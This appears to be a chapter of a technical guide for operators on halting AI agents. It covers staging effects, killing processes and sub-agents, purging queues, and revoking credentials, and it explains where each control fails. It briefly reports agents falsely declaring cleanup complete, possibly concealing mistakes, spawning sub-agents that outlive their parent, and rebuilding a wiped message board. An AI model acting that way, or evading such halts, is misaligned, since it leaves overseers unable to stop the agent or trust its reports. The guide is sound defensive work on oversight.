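The operator doesn't have to compensate for an effect that hasn't happened yet. *Cordon* describes a system that delays an agent's effects until the system has checked the whole task. File changes go into a copy of the workspace, which the agent sees as the real one. Messages and other outgoing requests go into an outbox. When the task ends, the system checks the changes and requests together, including which data went into which message. It then either applies the file changes and releases the approved requests, or discards both.

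Checking the task as a whole catches problems that no single call reveals. For example, an agent might read a log containing a secret key, summarise the log and prepare a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the message may give away the key. Cordon's evaluation used 45 workflows with risks of this sort, and a plain agent caused the harmful effect in all of them. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 of these effects in advance, detected five afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon's developers designed the workflows and adapted the rival defences themselves, so the perfect score mainly shows that Cordon works as designed.

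Its rollback test is more useful for cleanup. The team ran five scripted tasks in which an agent makes a mistake. They tested four methods of undoing the mistake and checked whether the work could continue afterward. Each method had 15 trials, and three of the four used Git.

| Method | Median file differences left behind | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |
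| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left untracked files behind. Cleaning removed those files, but Git did not restore changed file permissions, so one of the five tasks still failed. An operator who plans to rely on Git should save file permissions separately.

Staging increased the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a person approved every risky action. It also can't protect against changes that a tool makes by a route the system can't observe. If a crash interrupts a command, the system requires a manual review because it can't determine how far the command got. Halting the agent mid-command would create the same uncertainty.

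Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that Atomix, which also holds back irreversible effects, covers lost confirmations and partly completed tasks. They ran its demonstration program, which completed one branch of work and cleanly abandoned another. This checked that the software works but did not measure a success rate.

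With an outbox, the web shop's 300 emails and library version, the two worst entries on the list, would still have been waiting at 14:00, and the operator could have deleted them. The outbox would not have helped with the 12 servers, because the agent needed them running to continue. Staging suits effects whose results the agent does not need during the task, such as most emails and publications.

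### When nobody knows whether a call succeeded

A call that times out may have failed, may have succeeded without the reply arriving, or may still be in transit. A halt can cause the same uncertainty if it ends the process while the agent is waiting for a reply.

Zhu and colleagues set out when it is safe to retry a request. If the service supports idempotency keys and the key is still valid, the sender can repeat the request with the same key. Once the key has expired, a repeat may create a second effect. The sender can also check with the service whether the action happened, but a reply such as "No such invoice" may only mean that the request is still in progress or that the service's records lag behind. A negative answer justifies another attempt only after the longest time the service could take to complete the first request and show the result.

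After a halt, the operator usually wants the action not to happen, and this changes the advice. Repeating the request with a valid key would be safe against duplicates, but if the first request had failed, the repeat would carry out the halted agent's instruction. The operator should instead:

1. find the request in the log, with its key and the time the agent sent it
2. cancel it, if the service allows that
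3. ask the service whether the effect exists and, if it doesn't, wait out the maximum delay and ask again
4. compensate for the effect if it appears
5. keep the request on the list as unresolved if the service offers no reliable answer or no maximum delay

The wait guards against compensating before a delayed request takes effect. Suppose the shop's agent requested one more server just before 14:00 and the request timed out. At 14:01 the provider lists 12 servers, and the operator deletes them all and closes the case. At 14:03 the thirteenth server starts up and begins to cost $3 an hour.

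Compensating actions can also time out. The operator does want this kind of action to happen, so the right response is to repeat it with the same valid key.

Zhu and colleagues tested recovery strategies on simulated services, using 20 scenarios with 37 possible hidden outcomes. A strategy counted as successful only if the evidence showed that the task was complete and that nothing still in progress could spoil it. Stopping at once succeeded in two of the 37 cases. Four active strategies, from simple rules to a planner that looked several steps ahead, each succeeded in 28. Each handed six of the other nine to a person and left three unresolved. The planner took 9.5 seconds in total to choose actions, compared with 0.14 seconds for one set of rules, and saved only four of 192 units of simulated fees.

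That favours simple rules, at least when the operator knows how each service behaves. In the test, every strategy had a complete list of the possible outcomes, but real services rarely document their delays so fully. The operator can still collect each service's key lifetime, maximum delay and cancellation method before the run.

### Who should run the compensating actions

A halted agent cannot clean up after itself, because cleaning up requires more output and more tool calls. If the operator stopped it for doing something wrong, it may also repeat the mistake or conceal it while cleaning up. The agent has useful information about what it did and why, but most of this should be in the log. If nothing has gone wrong and the operator no longer needs the task, the operator can reasonably ask the agent to clean up first, as long as the operator treats this as part of the run and halts the agent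 afterwards.

Garcia-Molina and Salem assigned the undo steps to a separate component of the system. When one of a saga's parallel processes issues a command to abort the saga, this component kills all of the processes before it starts running the undo steps. An operator should follow the same order with sub-agents, since one that is still running could recreate what the cleanup has just removed.

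A second agent can also do the undoing. STRATUS, a multi-agent system for cloud operations, has a dedicated undo agent. A second agent can handle situations that no script anticipated, but it needs its own credentials and creates new effects that somebody has to track. If a planted instruction in a file misled the first agent, the second may read the same file and be misled too.

Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence on how well models do this work. They gave two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, 29 of the same 37 cases, with a fixed program checking every action before it ran. The models completed 9 of 58 attempts when working from the evidence alone, and 30 when a planner recommended the next action. Without the planner's advice, the program blocked 317 unsafe proposals, and the models wrongly declared the task complete 218 times.

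The simple rules completed 28 of the 37 cases, so they must have completed at least 20 of these 29. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the models could make only eight proposals per case, while the rules could make up to 96 decisions. Larger models would probably do better. Still, the false reports of completion are a good reason not to let any agent declare its own cleanup finished.

A fixed script is the best choice for undoing actions that the operator foresaw, because someone can test it before the run and it does the same thing each time. It may not account for later changes, so before each step it should compare the current state with the log and stop if another writer has changed that state since the agent did. A person should then take over, and should also decide what to do about unresolved calls, effects past the pivot and anything other people have already seen. A second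 agent can help that person by reading the records and drafting proposals, without permission to carry them out.

The operator also has to decide whether the script starts automatically. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a forward-only saga, in which the system restarts any unfinished task after a crash. If such a system treats a halt as a crash, it will resume the work the operator just stopped. The halt should therefore log an explicit order to abandon the task. If the operator suspects misconduct, automatic compensation may also destroy evidence of what the agent did by deleting its servers and files. In that case, the script should wait until someone has copied them, unless the side effect is causing harm in the meantime.

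## Stopping queued, scheduled and running work

Before repairing anything, the operator has to stop the work that the halted agent left running or waiting. Some of it runs on the agent's own machine, as threads and child processes. The rest is in sub-agents, queues, schedulers and other companies' services.

### Asking a process to end and killing it

On Linux, an operator can ask a process to end by sending it a terminate signal (SIGTERM). The process can then finish writing a file, release a lock or cancel a request it has sent, but it can also ignore the signal. A kill signal (SIGKILL) makes the operating system end the process at once, which may leave a half-written file or a lock that blocks other programs. Operators usually send SIGTERM first, wait a set time and then send SIGKILL if the process is still running. Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines,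 waits 30 seconds by default.

That wait can do harm after a halt, because many programs respond to a terminate signal by sending whatever they were holding back, such as a batch of emails. An operator can prevent this by cutting the process off from the network before sending the signal. Another signal, SIGSTOP, freezes a process without ending it, which keeps its memory available as evidence.

Both signals normally reach only the process the operator names. When a harness exits, its child processes keep running under a new parent assigned by the operating system, and the process list no longer links them to the agent. The operator should look for these child processes before killing the harness. Running the agent in a container from the start is easier still, because the operator can then stop everything in the container together. A supervisor, a program that restarts whatever exits, can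 bring the process back, so the operator has to disable the supervisor first.

Worker threads are harder to stop because they are part of the harness's own process. A harness runs a blocking tool in a worker thread so that the rest of the program doesn't have to wait for it. A debugger can list the threads, but Python has no safe way to end one from outside. An example on Python's bug tracker sets a five-second limit on a function in a worker thread. The program reports an error when the limit passes, but the function keeps printing lines indefinitely. asvetlov (2022), a Python core developer, replied that Python threads cannot be interrupted. The operator has to end the whole process, which also stops any healthy work in it.

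### Effects that arrive after a cancellation or timeout

Developers often build a harness with an agent framework, a software library that usually includes a way to cancel a run. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks to see whether cancellations and timeouts prevent side effects.

The tests needed no language model because they concerned what a framework does with a tool call already in progress. Khan wrote small programs in which a tool added an entry to a log at its commit point instead of causing a real effect. Before running each test, Khan defined a violation as an entry that appeared after the caller had seen the run end as cancelled or, in timeout tests, after the caller had received a timeout error. Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

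| Framework | Cancelling a blocking tool on a worker thread | Cancelling an asynchronous tool | Reaching a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Late effect | Clean | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect | No result | Clean |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect | Clean | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect | Clean | Clean for asynchronous tools; refuses to set a limit on blocking ones |
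| CrewAI | Late effect | No result | Reports the timeout only after the effect has happened |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Not applicable | Late effect | Late effect |

All five Python frameworks let the effect happen after cancellation when the tool ran on a worker thread. Python's asyncio can cancel an asynchronous tool when it yields control to wait. JavaScript cannot interrupt the equivalent code, so in LangGraph.js the effect still happened after the framework had acknowledged the cancellation. Even when cancellation succeeds, it stops only what has not yet left the process. If the tool was waiting for a reply from a payment service, that service already has the request.

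The OpenAI framework's refusal is useful because the developer learns about the problem before the run. CrewAI's timeout error is more likely to mislead. An operator who thought it meant the action had failed, and ran it again, would carry out the action twice.

These tests show that late effects can happen, but not how often. Khan also found two user reports of failed cancellations in public bug trackers. One was about part of a LangGraph agent that did not stop, and the other was about a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout, although Khan's timeout test of LlamaIndex found no such problem. Khan's main finding was that in all five frameworks with approval gates, another action in the same step could go ahead while a person was still deciding. Khan considers late effects less serious because each involves only one action in progress, though that action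 could be a script that rewrites two million database rows.

### Work that has to check for a cancellation

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a workflow engine that records each step of a long task so the task can resume after a crash. Temporal can deliver a cancellation to a running step only if the step sends heartbeats, periodic signals that it is still working. A blocking step without heartbeats committed its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation, while the same step with heartbeats received it and committed nothing. A step that overran its time limit also committed its effect after the caller had seen the timeout.

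Heartbeats make a clean stop possible but do not guarantee one. According to Temporal's *Activity Execution*, a step's code can catch the cancellation request and keep running, and Temporal delivers the request only once. A step that sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds may also keep working for almost 30 seconds before the request reaches it.

Temporal's automatic retries, which Khan switched off, add another risk in ordinary use because two copies of a step can run at once. Temporal normally retries a step that times out, but according to the Temporal forum thread *Activity don’t have retry and task is failed inside heartbeat period*, the timeout does not stop the first attempt. When that attempt finishes, Temporal rejects its report because the record of the attempt has already been removed.

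*Nexus* (2026), a paper on running agents across different machines, measured how much work can continue when a program does not check for cancellation. The test program was meant to write twelve records and was cancelled after the third. It wrote nothing more when it checked for cancellation before each write, but without the check it wrote all twelve, including eight or nine after the system had answered the cancellation request.

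### A gate outside the framework

To fix this, Khan proposes SoundGate, a separate program from which each tool must request permission just before it commits an effect. When the operator cancels a run, SoundGate refuses all later requests with that run's identifier. A surviving thread can finish its calculations but does not get permission to commit the effect. In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked the late effects on all six frameworks, and it still refused cancelled runs after Khan killed and restarted SoundGate. It added about one millisecond per write on a customer service benchmark, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to choose an action.

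The protection works only if every effect passes through the gate. Connecting a tool takes a standard 22-line Python wrapper, but somebody has to find every tool that needs one, and any tool they miss will act without permission. Khan also tested operating-system rules that let tools contact only the gate. Under these rules, a tool without the wrapper fails with a network error, which a developer is likely to notice. Effects through shared files or memory need separate restrictions. Khan's machine-checked proofs cover the gate's decisions but not the condition that every effect passes through it.

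SoundGate also cannot recall an effect it has released. Suppose it lets an agent put a message on a queue at 13:50, the operator cancels the run at 14:00, and a worker program acts on the message at 14:05. The cancellation stops the worker only if the worker also requests permission from the gate, using the agent's run identifier. Similarly, if a script requests permission only once, when it starts, the gate cannot stop its later writes.

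### Why MCP and A2A cancellations are only requests

Many tools run on someone else's server, where the operator can only request cancellation. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server should stop the work when it receives a request, but it may ignore the request if the work has already finished, is not recognised or cannot be cancelled (MCP, *Cancellation*, 2026). The official MCP library for Ruby never forces a tool's code to stop, so long-running tools have to check for cancellation themselves.

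The protocol also makes it hard to tell whether a cancellation worked, because the server should not reply to a cancelled request and the client should ignore any reply that arrives. The operator may therefore see no reply whether or not the work stopped.

Whether killing the harness cancels its open requests also depends on how the agent connects to the tool. Over HTTP, closing the connection counts as a cancellation, so killing the harness cancels them. A tool server that the harness runs on the same machine needs an explicit cancellation message, which the harness cannot send once killed. Where possible, the operator should have the harness send its cancellations before it exits.

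Longer Model Context Protocol (MCP) jobs can run as tasks, which have their own cancel command. MCP's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge the command, but the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the command, but after a halt the operator should keep the task's identifier and check its status until the server reports a final one. The server may delete old tasks, so the operator cannot put off checking indefinitely.

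Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents hand tasks to one another. Its *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* guarantees only that the server will try to cancel a task, which may already have finished or reached a stage that does not allow cancellation. A2A agents need not reveal their tools or internal state, so the operator may not be able to see what a remote agent has already started. The operator can request a list of tasks, but only those visible to the credential in use will appear. The operator should therefore save the list before revoking that credential.

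Agent Client Protocol's *Request cancellation stabilized* (2026) announced a standard cancellation message for a protocol that connects code editors to coding agents, but left it optional. A stricter rule would be hard to enforce. The announcement gives the example of a program that can do only one thing at a time, which can do little with a cancellation that arrives while it is busy.

Logs can also show work as cancelled when it is still running. *Agentao* (2026) describes an agent runtime that passes cancellations to tools that support them and records whether each call completed, failed or was cancelled. If a tool doesn't support cancellation, a "cancelled" entry is weak evidence that its work has stopped.

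### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

A sub-agent may run on another machine under its own credentials, so the operator has to check the harness's log, the process list, the cloud provider's job list and the model provider's usage records. The operator has to halt each sub-agent separately and then search for anything it started. Since a sub-agent can start another one during the search, the operator should first disable whatever launches new agents and then repeat the search until it finds nothing new.

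Some workflow systems let developers choose what happens to child tasks when the parent ends. Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* can leave the child running, ask it to cancel, or terminate it, which is the default. The *childPolicy* setting in Amazon's workflow service offers the same choices. These settings cover only children the agent started through the workflow system, so they would not stop a sub-agent it launched from a command line.

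Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues made a broader demand in *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper on designing AI systems that accept correction. They argued that people must remain able to shut a system down even as it creates new subsystems. They asked whether a system would have an incentive to preserve that ability, and no design they examined met all of their requirements. Operators of current agents can meet part of the demand with ordinary software, by making every sub-agent register under its parent's run identifier and stopping all of them together.

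Stopping one agent can also let others go ahead. The orchestrator in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) kills a cancelled subtask's process but by default lets tasks that depended on it continue with a placeholder result. Other agents may also have already read the halted agent's output. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) counted 76 harmful actions that could still be prevented when an alarm went off. Agents had issued only one of them by then, so clearing a queue would have missed the other 75.

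Newly started agents can also repeat the problem. In July 2026, agents used a package service at OpenAI as a message board. Staff halted the experiments and wiped the service, but Zhan and colleagues report that new agents had built another message board within two days.

An operator may not have the authority to stop a sub-agent in another organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish systems in which one organisation controls every agent from those in which several organisations share rules but none controls every agent. In a shared system, the operator needs the name of someone at the other organisation who can stop its agent, preferably before the run starts.

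### Draining or purging a queue

A message queue holds requests until worker programs process them. After a halt, the operator should first pause the workers, which prevents further effects without deleting anything. The operator can then list the waiting messages with the queue's management tool. If each message includes the identifier of the run that sent it, the operator can quickly find the messages the agent sent.

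Draining a queue means blocking new messages and letting the workers process those already queued. This lets every remaining effect happen, so it suits messages that the operator would have approved anyway. It can also finish a half-completed task, such as announcing a price change to the remaining customers when half have already been told. Purging deletes the messages without processing them. This prevents their effects, but it may also delete other people's orders and destroy evidence of what the agent requested. If the queue contains both the agent's messages and other people's, the operator should copy them all, delete only the agent's and let the workers process the rest. If sorting would take too long, the operator can set the workers to refuse messages from the halted run.

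A purge can miss messages that a worker has taken but not confirmed as finished. RabbitMQ, a widely used queue program, does not purge these messages. If the operator then kills the worker, its unconfirmed messages return to the queue, and another worker processes them. The operator should therefore stop the workers, wait for unconfirmed messages to return and only then purge. Many systems also move messages that fail repeatedly to a separate dead-letter queue, from which someone may later send them back.

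A retry record is an instruction to repeat a failed request. It may be stored in a queue, a workflow engine or the memory of the program that sent the request. Deleting the record prevents the next attempt but doesn't stop one already in progress. Resuming a saved, paused run can also repeat effects. Khan found that LangGraph restarts a step from the beginning when a run resumes, so anything the step did before the pause happens twice. This is another reason to log the halt as an order to abandon the task.

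Retries can also keep a service overloaded after the original cause has gone. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this on a server that runs language models. Without retries, service recovered 480 to 540 seconds after a burst of traffic. With retries, and with the server still working on abandoned attempts, it delivered none of the calls made in the 720 seconds after the burst. Cancelling abandoned attempts raised the share of calls delivered to between 13% and 38% across three models. The operator should therefore turn off retries as well as cancelling the attempts they have produced.

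### Schedules, webhooks, pipelines and cloud jobs

Some work has no running process to find until a set time or an event starts it. Cron, the standard Linux scheduler, starts programs at set times. A continuous-integration pipeline automatically builds, tests and often deploys code after each change.

| Where the work waits | How to find it | How to stop it | How the stop can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
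| Timers and cron jobs | List the entries for every user account, the system timers and any scheduler inside an application | Delete or disable the entry | A run that has already started continues, and some schedulers later catch up on missed runs |
| Webhooks | Check the settings of every service the agent could reach | Delete the webhook at the service that sends the calls | The sender may still deliver or retry calls that it queued earlier |
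| Continuous-integration pipelines | List running and waiting jobs, then check the repository for triggers | Cancel the jobs and disable the triggers | A deployment step may already have changed the live servers |
| Jobs at a cloud provider | List jobs in every account and region | Cancel each job and check its final state | The job may continue, or an automatic rule may start a replacement |

Suspending a schedule is less reliable than deleting it. Depending on the schedule's settings, Kubernetes may start a missed job as soon as someone lifts the suspension. The operator should save a copy of the schedule before deleting it, because it may be the only record of what the agent had scheduled. The time zone also affects when a job will run locally. A job set for 02:00 UTC runs at 21:00 the previous evening in New York in winter.

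In A2A, a client can give a remote agent a webhook address to call whenever a task changes. The calls continue until the task finishes or someone deletes the webhook, even if the client is halted. If each call starts another program, the halted client's task can keep triggering new work. Deleting the webhook is more reliable than shutting down the receiving address, because some senders retry failed calls and deliver them once the address is available again.

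Cancelling a pipeline may not stop all of its steps. GitHub Actions, for example, still runs steps that a developer has set to always run. Developers often use this setting for cleanup, but an agent that can edit the pipeline could apply it to any step. The operator should read the pipeline's definition before relying on cancellation.

Cloud providers may also accept a cancellation before they know whether it will work. *Cancel a Task*, a guide to NVIDIA's infrastructure service, calls cancellation "best-effort" and tells clients to check the task again for its final state. The operator should do the same with any provider and also look for any rule that starts new jobs to replace stopped ones.

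### The web shop from 14:00

The web shop's operator halts the agent at 14:00, leaving 40 queued messages, a running sub-agent and a job set for 02:00. Suppose the shop's workers process four messages a minute in order of arrival. If nobody acts, all 40 will have taken effect by 14:10.

| Time | What the operator does | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 14:01 | Pauses the workers | They have processed four of the agent's messages, and 36 remain |
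| 14:02 | Cuts off the sub-agent's network access, freezes it and looks for its child processes | The sub-agent has added five messages since 14:00 |
| 14:04 | Copies the sub-agent's logs and memory, then kills it and its child processes | Nothing from this sub-agent can add to the queue or the schedule |
| 14:05 | Saves a copy of the 02:00 job and deletes it | The schedule contains only the shop's own jobs |
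| 14:07 | Copies every message in the queue | The copy holds 48 messages: 41 from the agents and seven from customers |
| 14:12 | Deletes the 41 messages and restarts the workers | The workers process the seven customer messages in under two minutes |
| 02:05 | Checks the scheduler's log and the database | Neither shows a run at 02:00 |

Pausing the workers comes first because one command keeps the remaining messages from taking effect, whoever sent them. Deleting the job comes after stopping the sub-agent, because the sub-agent could otherwise schedule the job again. Purging the queue at 14:07 would have deleted the seven customer messages, while draining it would have carried out all 41 of the agents' requests within 12 minutes. The workers processed four messages before 14:01, and their effects need repair.

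## Revoking the agent's credentials and delegated access

The web shop's operator has dealt with the queue, the sub-agent and the 02:00 job, but anyone with a copy of the agent's access key can still start new work. The operator has to revoke every credential the agent held, every credential it created and every permission it passed to another agent.

### How each kind of credential ends

Some services check a credential against a central record on every request, so deleting the record ends access. Others accept self-contained tokens, which carry their own permissions and expiry time. A service can check such a token without contacting the issuer, so the token may keep working until it expires, even after the issuer revokes it.

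*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes both designs for OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without the password. The program sends an access token with each request and uses a longer-lived refresh token to get new access tokens.

The API key delays in the table below are measurements from *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026). The other times come from AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, Microsoft, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026).

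| Authority | How to withdraw it | When that takes effect | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Change it and sign out every session | At the next sign-in; within minutes for open sessions in several Microsoft services | Older sessions and tokens, if the service does not end them |
| API key | Delete it at the provider | 8 to 23 minutes for older Google keys; about one minute for newer Gemini keys | Any credential somebody created with it |
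| OAuth refresh token | Send a revocation request | At once, apart from delays between servers | Access tokens, on some servers |
| OAuth access token | Send a revocation request if the server accepts one; otherwise wait | At expiry if nobody can revoke it, which for Microsoft means 60 to 90 minutes | Work the service has already accepted |
| Temporary cloud session | Block sessions that began before a cut-off | The cut-off at AWS is about 30 seconds after the request | Sessions opened after the cut-off |
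| SSH key | Delete the matching public key from every server | At the next login | Open sessions and the programs started from them |
| Service account | Disable it, block it with a rule or delete it | A rule change at Google typically takes two minutes, but can take seven or more | Tokens, which work again if someone re-enables the account too early |
| Grant to a sub-agent | Withdraw it wherever a service checks it | Depends on the service | Permissions from other agents, and grants the sub-agent passed on |

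RFC 7009, the OAuth standard for token revocation, requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. A success reply is also weak evidence that a token was revoked, because the server sends the same reply when the token in the request is invalid. An operator who submits a garbled token will therefore see a success message while the real token keeps working.

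A program can use this method only for its own tokens, so the operator should save the harness's tokens and login details before wiping its machine. Parecki's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft standard, would let a security tool revoke all of a user's tokens with one request. That would suit an agent with its own account. But according to South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents often act as their user, without a separate identity. In that case, the request would sign the person out too.

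One refused request doesn't prove that a deleted key has stopped working. In Leon's ten trials, deleted Google API keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, and acceptance was erratic. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Google at first declined to fix the delay, but reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delay may now be shorter. Leon recommends treating deleting an API key as a 30-minute operation. Google's service account keys stopped working in about five seconds.

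AWS cannot recall a temporary session, which may last up to 36 hours, but it checks the session's permissions at every request, according to its *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. The operator can therefore add a rule that refuses requests from all sessions opened before a cut-off. But the rule affects everyone who uses the same role, a set of permissions that several programs may share. It also doesn't apply to later sessions, so an agent that can still open one regains full access.

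To block only the agent, the operator can use a source identity, a label that stays with a session even when the session takes on another role. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, the operator has to set the label when the session opens, and nobody can change it afterward. The operator should also explicitly deny access instead of just removing the role's permissions, because a resource such as a storage bucket may grant the agent access directly.

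Google Cloud cannot revoke the access tokens of service accounts, which are accounts for programs. These tokens last up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has extended them. Blocking the account with a rule stops the tokens from reaching sensitive services and keeps the account available for investigation. After disabling an account, the operator must wait out the full token lifetime before enabling it again. If the agent had access through a group, removing it from the group may not take effect for hours.

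Microsoft can end access before a token expires, but for programs' accounts this works only on requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's main programming interface for Microsoft 365 data, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. The developer also has to opt in, and the feature excludes managed identities, the accounts that Microsoft's cloud maintains for programs.

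The identity software company Okta offers a "kill switch" for AI agents, which an administrator must operate by hand in three places. It prevents the agent from obtaining new tokens, but existing tokens keep working until they expire or the administrator revokes them separately.

### Acknowledged but not enforced

A large system may check permissions at many gateways, each with its own stored copy of the rules. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a revocation reaches only some of the gateways. Their system had eight gateways and two receivers that passed revocations on to them. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but a deliberate network fault kept one receiver from reaching its four gateways. Of 225 later calls, 112 still took effect.

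That was every call assigned to the four cut-off gateways, so the figure reflects the test's design, not how often such faults occur. The sender had nevertheless received a success message from both receivers. In a test with a live agent, the gateways refused all 31 calls made after the revocation when delivery was normal. With the fault, they allowed 344 calls, which caused 145 effects.

Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when every known gateway has confirmed that it enforces the change and nobody has observed a forbidden effect during a set period. An operator who can't get these confirmations can at least send a harmless test request with the revoked credential through each gateway.

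### Work that passed its permission check earlier

A request that has already passed its permission check may still go ahead even if every server enforces the revocation. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) separates closing future use from closing work already authorised. The operator needs to do both, so that nobody can obtain a new authorisation and no earlier approval can still lead to an unwanted effect.

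Santos-Grueiro tested revocation on Kafka, a system that programs use to exchange streams of records through servers called brokers. Kafka's ordinary command for deleting a permission could report success while one broker still applied the old rule, and in all ten trials that broker allowed a write. Waiting until every broker had applied the deletion prevented later use of the permission. But when Santos-Grueiro paused a write just after its permission check, waited for every broker to apply the deletion, and then released the write, Kafka still stored the record.

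The repair, Effect Fence, works in four steps:

1. Each write records the version of the permissions under which Kafka approved it.
2. Before Kafka stores the record, the write must obtain a lease, which it holds until the record is stored.
3. A revocation closes that version of the permissions, so no write can obtain a new lease under it.
4. The revocation reports success only when every broker has applied the deletion and no old lease remains.

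An old write therefore either fails or finishes before the operator sees the success message. With the fence, none of the old writes in ten trials arrived after that message, and all ten legitimate writes went through. Once the brokers' reports were up to date, the fence usually added about 19 milliseconds to a revocation. It also reduced Kafka's write throughput by 15% to 19%. The prototype covers one kind of write on a fixed set of servers, so a Kafka operator can't deploy it as is.

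Santos-Grueiro found similar gaps in three other systems by pausing work on purpose:

- **Kubernetes:** a request to create an object had passed its check when Santos-Grueiro deleted the permission behind it. Kubernetes refused new requests but still created the object in all 30 trials. Checking the permission again just before storage prevented this.
- **NATS:** after a purge of this messaging system, its counters showed no remaining messages. A program that had already received one still acted on it in all 30 trials. Waiting for the program to finish before reporting success closed the gap.
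- **GitHub:** an application approved one version of a code change, but the tool that GitHub offers to agents merged a newer version that nobody had approved. GitHub's own programming interface can tie a merge to the approved version, and in 25 trials it refused every merge where the code had changed.

Santos-Grueiro chose the cases for variety, so they don't show how common the problem is. The GitHub case does suggest that operators should clean up through a provider's own interface where they can. In a wider check, the agent tools kept the provider's safety control intact in only 11 of 20 operations.

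If there is no fence, the operator can revoke the permission, wait for the maximum time a request can take, and then check the data again.

### Withdrawing permissions during the run

An operator has less to revoke after a halt if the agent loses each permission once the agent no longer needs it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor that does this for coding agents. If a task briefly requires a second file, PORTICO gives the agent a temporary handle for that file and withdraws the handle when, for example, the tests pass.

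Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed their tasks in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reuse an old permission, PORTICO refused in all ten runs and the other version allowed it in all ten. In six separate scripted cases, PORTICO blocked every late write and the version without revocation allowed them all.

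These tests were very small, and the two versions differed only in whether they revoked permissions, so the result was almost certain in advance. It shows that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often agents misuse old permissions. A call that PORTICO has already approved can also take effect after revocation unless PORTICO rechecks the handle just before the effect.

Revoking permissions early can prevent an agent from completing its task. Across 42 combinations of real code projects and models, PORTICO completed 31 tasks, while the version that kept permissions open completed 42. Some permissions ended before the agent had finished using them, and it had no approved way to get them back.

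### Agents that share authority

When an operator revokes the access of an agent that has passed permissions to others, the operator must also decide which of those others should lose access. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes two opposite errors, revoking too much and revoking too little. Suppose agents A and B both authorise agent C, and C authorises D. If the operator withdraws A's grant and revokes everything below it, C and D stop even though B's grant to C is still valid. Suppose instead that only A authorises C, and that D belongs to another organisation. A revocation limited to the operator's own organisation then stops C but not D.

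VERA treats the grants as a network that starts from the people or systems with original authority. If G is the set of all grants and reach(G) is the set of agents connected to an original authority, withdrawing grant e should stop exactly these agents:

reach(G) − reach(G without e)

An agent loses access only if every chain of grants leading to it includes the withdrawn grant. In the example with two authorising agents, no agent meets this condition, so C and D both keep their access.

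An operator who withdraws several grants has to calculate their combined effect. Suppose A and B have each granted access to C, and the operator withdraws both grants but checks them one at a time. Each check finds that C still has the other grant, so C keeps its access. Removing both grants from the network before checking gives the right answer.

Liu and colleagues replayed 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. VERA preserved all 320 shared agents that revoking the whole tree would have stopped. In larger artificial networks, revoking the whole tree unnecessarily stopped 6 to 80 agents on average, depending on network size and density. VERA assumes that one valid grant is enough, so it doesn't fit systems that require two approvals. It also only calculates which agents should lose access, and other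 software must deliver the revocation.

After a halt for misconduct, the operator should revoke all the credentials and access the halted agent held, no matter who granted them, and every grant the agent made. VERA's rule then determines which other agents keep their access. An agent that keeps its access may still be working on a task from the halted agent, so the operator has to cancel that task separately.

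### Credentials that expire unless someone renews them

Expiry ends access even if nobody remembers to revoke the credential. For example, a control program could issue an agent a five-minute credential and renew it every minute. If the operator halts the agent or loses contact with it, the renewals stop and the credential expires within five minutes. Such a credential fails closed, which means a fault removes access instead of leaving it open.

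An expiry time also works when a revocation message can't get through, because the gateway needs only a working clock to enforce it. Liu, Yu and Zhang point out that no protocol can guarantee that an unreachable gateway is notified of a change.

Something outside the agent has to renew its credentials. An OAuth refresh token doesn't meet this condition, because any surviving copy of the harness can use it to obtain new access tokens. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 14 days or more (Mohammad, 2024, *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold*), so access can continue long after a 90-minute access token expires. The agent must also be unable to create credentials that outlast its own, or it could use a five-minute credential to create a 90-day key.

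Short credential lifetimes can interrupt legitimate work. South notes that long tasks may outlive their first access tokens, and a broken control program would stop every agent that depends on it. Short lifetimes are still the better default for most agents, because an interrupted task is usually easier to repair than the work of an agent whose access nobody can cut off. AWS's temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes, so an operator who wants a shorter limit has to add a separate check.

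### Revoking first and cleaning up under another identity

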